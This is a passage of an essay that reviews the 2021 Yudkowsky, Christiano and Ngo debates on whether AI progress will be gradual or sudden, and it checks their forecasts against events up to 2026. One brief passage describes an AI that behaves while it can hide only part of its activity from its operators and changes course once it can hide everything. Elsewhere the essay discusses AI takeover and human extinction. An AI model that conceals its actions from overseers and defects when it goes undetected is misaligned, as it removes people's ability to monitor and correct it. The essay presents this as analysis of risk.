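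Ngo thought humans would smooth out many thresholds by doing whatever AI couldn't do yet. He argued that early humans, who had no such help, would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a similar objection. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much further while its alignment does not. Pope opposes an argument based on an analogy with evolution, which built a much faster optimiser, the human mind, that went on to achieve things beyond anything evolution had built into it. According to this argument, training might likewise build something inside an AI that improves faster than training can improve it.

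Pope responds that evolution was unusually wasteful. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the mix of genes is passed on. Culture gave humans a way to keep what they had learned. Gradient descent changes the network directly, so training an AI doesn't create the same backlog of lost learning.

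This weakens the analogy, but "no evidence" is too strong. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, so the contrast with humans is less sharp than Pope makes it. Explaining one jump also doesn't rule out others. Present AI systems still lose much of what they work out during a task unless somebody saves it or trains on it. In November 2021, Yudkowsky sketched a story in which a laboratory publishes what looks like a 20 per cent improvement, and another team adapts it to make continual learning "work at all" in a system that then accumulates knowledge. If Ngo and Pope are right about why humans took off, a step like that is one of the more plausible candidates for an AI equivalent.

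### Cheetahs and engineers

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about human evolution again on 4 November 2021. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine a substance called G that brains produce and that can be used to make other things. A small amount of G is not worth much. Humans still couldn't outrun cheetahs a thousand years ago, and by the time they built cars, the contest was nearly over. Before then, an investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have put money into muscles and tendons, and might have envied falcons, but would have had no reason to copy humans.

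In the analogy, faster cheetahs stand for more profitable robots, and the human lineage stands for AGI research. Yudkowsky wanted to show that AGI might attract little investment until very late, because its early versions would lose to specialised machines. There would then not be many well-funded competitors to make its arrival gradual. If AI followed the human pattern exactly, an AGI would become able to build better robots about an hour before it could take over the world. He said this scenario described what had happened with humans and was not his median estimate for AI.

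Christiano accepted the comparison up to that point, but thought it left out the important question. Yudkowsky was asking when an AGI would be a better robot, while Christiano cared about when it could replace the engineers who design robots. Evolution has no equivalent, because no engineers designed cheetahs. Even if AGI were a separate branch of technology, Christiano expected it to be mediocre before it was great, and the mediocre version to be "spectacularly valuable" for research and development.

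Christiano's version fits later events better. In 2026, METR found AI speeding up research at Anthropic well before it could replace the engineers. Investors also committed money before there were profitable robots. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, points out that Anthropic's share offering that November was the largest in history. Yudkowsky could still answer that language models are another kind of cheetah and that the human line is somewhere else. It is hard to prove him wrong because he hadn't said what the human line would look like.

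Yudkowsky thought Christiano's model required early humans to have been excellent at many things long before agriculture, and Christiano said they were. He claimed that human brains control bodies better than other animals' brains do, and that elephants win fights because of their size. He expected that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat a real elephant in a fight without tools, at least after some practice or a short period of evolution. Yudkowsky found this strange but allowed that it might be true after practice.

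The point of the elephant example was that one kind of brain might be good for both science and movement. If so, progress towards AGI should show up early in ordinary robots and other products. Christiano hadn't checked his claim with zoologists. He said that if it was wrong, the world would be more like Yudkowsky's picture, but that this alone would not persuade him of a fast takeoff.

Ngo conceded that human history looks more like Yudkowsky's model in that one species came to dominate and its nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind. But companies, unlike species, can pool money and researchers. Yudkowsky also used the human example selectively, since he didn't think that humans' development of morality was a reason to expect kind AIs. Both were entitled to pick out features of the human case, but each choice needs an argument beyond the analogy itself.

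### What language models show

By 2021, chimps and humans could also be compared with GPT-3, whose generality Yudkowsky called "weirdly shallow". He thought GPT-3 was less intelligent than a chimp and covered so many subjects only because gradient descent can take in far more data than any animal encounters. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a network has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, gradually building a model of the world. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more requires more understanding, but doubted that networks like GPT could keep deepening their understanding this way until it matched that of humans.

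Yudkowsky did grant that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who seemed to have predicted something like it. He considered Amodei's view close to Christiano's. But he still wasn't convinced that the same design would reach human level with 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 10 trillion training examples. That is about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3's 175 billion.

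Ngo looked for a test that would separate their views. He expected AI to become better at scientific research than a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence before it reached AGI. That person has the core of generality, if there is one, and a brain much like Einstein's. Ngo said it would be surprising if the limits of AI without a core fell in the narrow gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that the limits fell below both. He said that GPT-3 could not invent a handaxe if nobody had ever seen one. If a successor could hold its own against an economics professor, he would want to know whether its points were new or came from the internet.

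Mathematics has since supplied points that are certainly new. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the result as a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. A dinner companion had asked Aaronson the night before whether such a proof was still several years away.

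The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. No readable version exists. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

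Claude could not have read this proof anywhere, so recombining remembered arguments does not fully explain how it found the proof. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI without much general intelligence stays below the tenth percentile in science. Either such AI can go much further in science than Yudkowsky suspected, or models like Claude now have much of the depth he found lacking in GPT-3. The result clearly supports Ngo's expectation of superhuman theorem-proving before AGI.

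It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's larger view, though. In September 2021, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ended, and he considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Lean checks quickly and reliably whether a step is valid, so a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts, while someone inventing the handaxe has to test ideas by breaking stones.

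Better evidence for a core would be a model that improved greatly at one kind of work and also became much better at unrelated kinds without training in them. Ngo's view implies more limited transfer. He predicted that a human-level AI trained only to answer questions would find real-world tasks almost as hard as chimps find science. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, doubted this because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimps and doing science. Companies now train the same models on text, mathematics, programming and practical tasks, so when a model improves at all of them, it is hard to tell whether an ability learned in one area carried over to the others or the model was trained in several abilities separately.

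## Gradual progress or jumps: the exchange with Christiano

Even if there is a core of generality, weaker AI might transform the world before anyone builds a system that has it. Christiano argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that it would. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, bringing almost as much growth and military power.
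3. People invest heavily in what is useful, so they will build each version about as early as they can.
4. AI's impact therefore rises fairly smoothly, and very powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

He also proposed a testable prediction, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. An economy that speeds up gradually has to spend some time growing at around 19 per cent, while one that jumps can skip that stage.

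When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay on the evening of 14 September, Yudkowsky took the opposite side. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until everyone suddenly died. This makes the test a poor bet, because he would not be alive to collect if he were right.

### 95 per cent of the technology

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but thought this often didn't matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago, there was a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it was useless as a source of power.

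Yudkowsky rejected the claim that the slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful. His main example of 95 per cent of the technology without 10 per cent of the impact was chimps. He also pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these weren't working aircraft that were just 80 per cent slower.

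Thresholds can also depend on an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave. A slight improvement that makes it certain it can hide everything removes that reason, so its behaviour may change completely.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came back to these examples a week later. Christiano pointed out that the Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, which was also why so few people had been working on flight. He thought the atomic bomb fit Yudkowsky's picture better than almost any other technology. But the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. Christiano agreed that he was thinking of AI as an industry and Yudkowsky of AI as an innovation. He thought innovations start small and become more like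 industries as they grow large enough to matter.

Yudkowsky's examples of Bitcoin and the Wright Flyer show that a technology can work for years before it has much effect on the world, but this delay is what Christiano expects. An example supports the jump view only if something went from useless to world-changing before anyone could react, and human evolution is the only one of Yudkowsky's examples that comes close.

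### Neglected corners

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would find the right path in time. He said big advances often come from places where few people are looking. Many companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was trying to build a similar system. He thought Christiano's essay assumed a world without secrets, where nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He argued that in such a world, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready when Covid arrived.

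Christiano accepted that his view depended on something like this assumption. He told Yudkowsky in November that anything close to transformative AI would have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. A big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. So far his expectation has held, since the leading systems of 2026 were developed from language models and come from some of the world's richest laboratories.

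Christiano was less sure about the size of individual advances. When he, Cotra and Yudkowsky looked at the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, he read it as cutting the computing power needed by a factor of about 100 for English–German translation and 10 for English–French. This surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said that in a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea worth even a fourfold increase in computing power. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for such an idea since then, but they are hard to use as a test. By an innovation he meant something that took little work compared with what had already gone into the problem, and large laboratories put a lot of work into reasoning models.

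### What Yudkowsky told Ngo to expect

Ngo and Yudkowsky had talked earlier that day about what the world would look like before AGI. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend, mainly because of regulation. He said builders could already manufacture houses cheaply, but the established industry had lobbied for rules that prevented it. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time was spent getting permission. He therefore expected AI to raise output mostly by finding ways around the rules. He could even imagine output falling by 5 per cent if language models could automatically file lawsuits and environmental objections. He expected the change to be sudden when it came, because regulation would not hold back nanomachines that eat the biosphere.

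Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but didn't think it was nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff, though he admitted he had no strong arguments for this yet. Cotra and Christiano later argued that chips, data centres, factories, solar panels and shipping could all grow a great deal without AI having to build houses or treat patients. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. These are good reasons to expect some of the economy to speed up, but an industry that makes up a few per cent of output can grow very fast before the total changes much.

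Yudkowsky's simplest guess was that governments would not react in advance. He expected them to prepare about as much as they had for the mortgage crisis of 2007, and put the chance of this at over 50 per cent for any single government, such as the American or British one. He thought the best anyone could hope for was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders. If governments did act, he expected them to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, as when American regulators stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests.

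Ngo answered that Covid could also be taken as evidence that governments will accept enormous losses to restrict new technology and avoid even a small risk. He meant this to show that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomy interpretation, not as a prediction. He also asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them or even realised they were an option. This counts in Ngo's favour, since anyone who assumed that governments don't react would have failed to predict one of the largest government reactions in living memory.

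Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's limit on cooperation would still apply after a century of change in a decade, with people ten times richer. Yudkowsky didn't expect that world to exist, because he didn't expect a long stage of half-capable AI. In November he added that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI systems could dramatically raise output and people were actually using them to do it. He said that no single principle ruled this out, but that several ordinary things would have to go differently than he expected.

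Yudkowsky thought this period would end when an AI could make two strawberries identical down to the cell. He used this task to define a powerful AI when he didn't want to begin by arguing about pivotal acts. He allowed that there might be a safe way to build such an AI, but expected the dangerous way to come first. Christiano disputed this order of events in his 2022 post "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", arguing that by the time an AI could decisively overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs would already have either killed them in more boring ways or radically advanced human research.

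Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. He later called this incautious, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". He held more firmly to the claim that whoever built AGI could also build a self-driving car, but might not get it approved before the world ended.

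### Go and Atari

Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo as a surprise to people who reasoned like Christiano, so Christiano worked out how large the surprise was. Go programs have Elo ratings, in which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 76 per cent. By his estimate, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year:

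3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

DeepMind had achieved this in about five years, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano first lowered that figure to seven to nine years, because AlphaZero used more hardware while playing and because self-play exaggerates differences at the top. His final best guess was about ten years, up from five or six at the start of the day.

He didn't think this was strong evidence against his view. Very little work had gone into Go before DeepMind arrived with a large team, and he expects fast progress in such cases. At first he also argued that DeepMind was only slightly ahead of schedule in beating the best humans. After working through the Elo figures, he said he had understated how much of the gain was needed to reach Lee Sedol's level.

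Yudkowsky suspected that people had found the trend after they knew the answer. He didn't remember anyone in the field announcing a year beforehand that they were about to beat the top professionals. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee, and he hadn't disagreed with them. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. The date shows that the data wasn't put together in hindsight, but Christiano could still have chosen to rely on it in hindsight. A ten-year lead is a big jump, but how much we can infer from it about AGI depends on whether AGI comes from a field as neglected as Go was.

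The next example went better for Christiano. On 3 November, Yudkowsky posted a paper about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had used 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that reused old frames, though MuZero also played better. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

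Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the next day discussing EfficientZero. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the more data-efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that data efficiency had improved by factors of about four and two in the previous two years, so another fourfold improvement was not extraordinary. He also doubted that DeepMind had been trying very hard to improve it. Almost immediately, DeepMind published similar results, and Beth Barnes heard from a friend there that the company had tried the main technique earlier, before it was focusing on data efficiency.

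Holden Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't dropped the argument when the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, since he had first thought the gain was between 10 and 100 times. He agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary, and later told Christiano "you win a Bayes point". It was only one point, but it is useful because Christiano had given his explanation before the facts came in.

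### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one concrete disagreement with a deadline. They disagreed about how likely it was that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or higher.

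A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, a factor of two, while no gold would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, a factor of about 1.1. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a reader commented under the post that Christiano had confirmed the result.

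Christiano had written in advance that a win would lead him to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. The first change multiplies the odds by about 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1. He reasoned that a win would suggest takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling. But he warned that the bet provided little evidence about crowded or profitable fields, because few people worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

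Two of the biggest AI companies won the medals with general-purpose models, rather than a small team winning with a specialised prover. Christiano was wrong about how soon this would happen, but his view predicts winners of this kind, which weakens the case for such a large change of mind.

He had also put only 4 per cent on an AI solving the "hardest problem" in any of those years. This would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four problems, taking up to three days over some of them, and finished one point short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But that was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and they failed to solve it. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, the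 only one that both companies' models missed. Christiano's forecast held, partly because of an exception he had written three years earlier.

### The record since 2021

Investment has gone much as Christiano expected. He put spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and thought it would reach trillions. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a chip factory. He suggested that $50 billion for a single AGI project would favour Christiano's view a little, and that $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021, and in early 2026 it planned to spend around $180 billion that year, largely on servers and data centres. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion. Neither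 the $180 billion nor the $81 billion was for a single AGI project, so Yudkowsky's figures don't strictly apply, but Christiano predicted spending on this scale, which was merely compatible with Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano's forecast about Nvidia turned out badly. He thought the company was selling its GPUs at a tenfold markup and that competitors would soon erode it. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia rose 70 per cent. According to Nvidia's accounts, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65 per cent in the year to January 2022 to 75 per cent in the year to January 2025. Yudkowsky had reasonably asked how one company could keep such a lead if Christiano was right about competition. The margin suggests that heavy investment doesn't always close a gap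 quickly.

Christiano also expected revenue from OpenAI's Codex to start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most about $80 million by the fourth year. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. Yudkowsky had declined to predict a path for Codex, but said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product like Codex or animated AI companions. He had also told Ngo that humanlike companions wouldn't surprise him. A Gallup survey, reported by 404 Media in November 2026, found that 33 per cent of people aged 15 to 22 across 16 countries had used AI as a companion.

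World output has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky said it would. The International Monetary Fund put growth at a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. AI has become very capable without much effect on the measure Christiano chose, though this doesn't contradict him, because he gave no date for the acceleration. He had put the chance that an automated proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would come before sustained growth of 7 per cent a year at one in three, and it did. Yudkowsky had hoped to count such a proof as a sign of his own view, and it should count a little, although Christiano had said it wouldn't be very surprising because he wasn't sure how closely formal mathematics was tied to useful work.

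Christiano gave Tesla a one in three chance of full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, a 10 per cent chance of having reached about half of the big American cities. Neither happened, and his forecasts had implied a 60 per cent chance (2/3 × 0.9) of that. Yudkowsky's remark was already doubtful when he made it, because Waymo had been selling driverless rides around Phoenix since 2020. By 2025 Waymo was selling them in several large cities.

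Governments have taken some action, but little of it jointly. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not sign it. This limited cooperation is closer to Yudkowsky's guess than to the deep cooperation he ruled out.

### A faster smooth trend

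The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

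A curve like this fits Christiano's picture, in which each model is somewhat better than the last and the weaker ones are already valuable. But Yudkowsky also predicted that the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its overtaking the best humans would keep getting shorter. This has happened in mathematics, where AI went from a silver medal in July 2024 to gold a year later and the Riemann Hypothesis 16 months after that. Christiano also expected these transitions to take years, not decades, so the acceleration alone does little to distinguish their views. A sudden jump above the trend, from a method that few people were working on, would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky.

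The pace matters more for how long people have to prepare. Going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, requires 2.6 doublings. That would take about a year and a half at seven months per doubling, or about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the horizon keeps growing this fast while adoption stays slow, AI could become extremely powerful before world output has doubled within any four-year period. Christiano's prediction would then fail his own test, even though the technology had improved as smoothly as he said.
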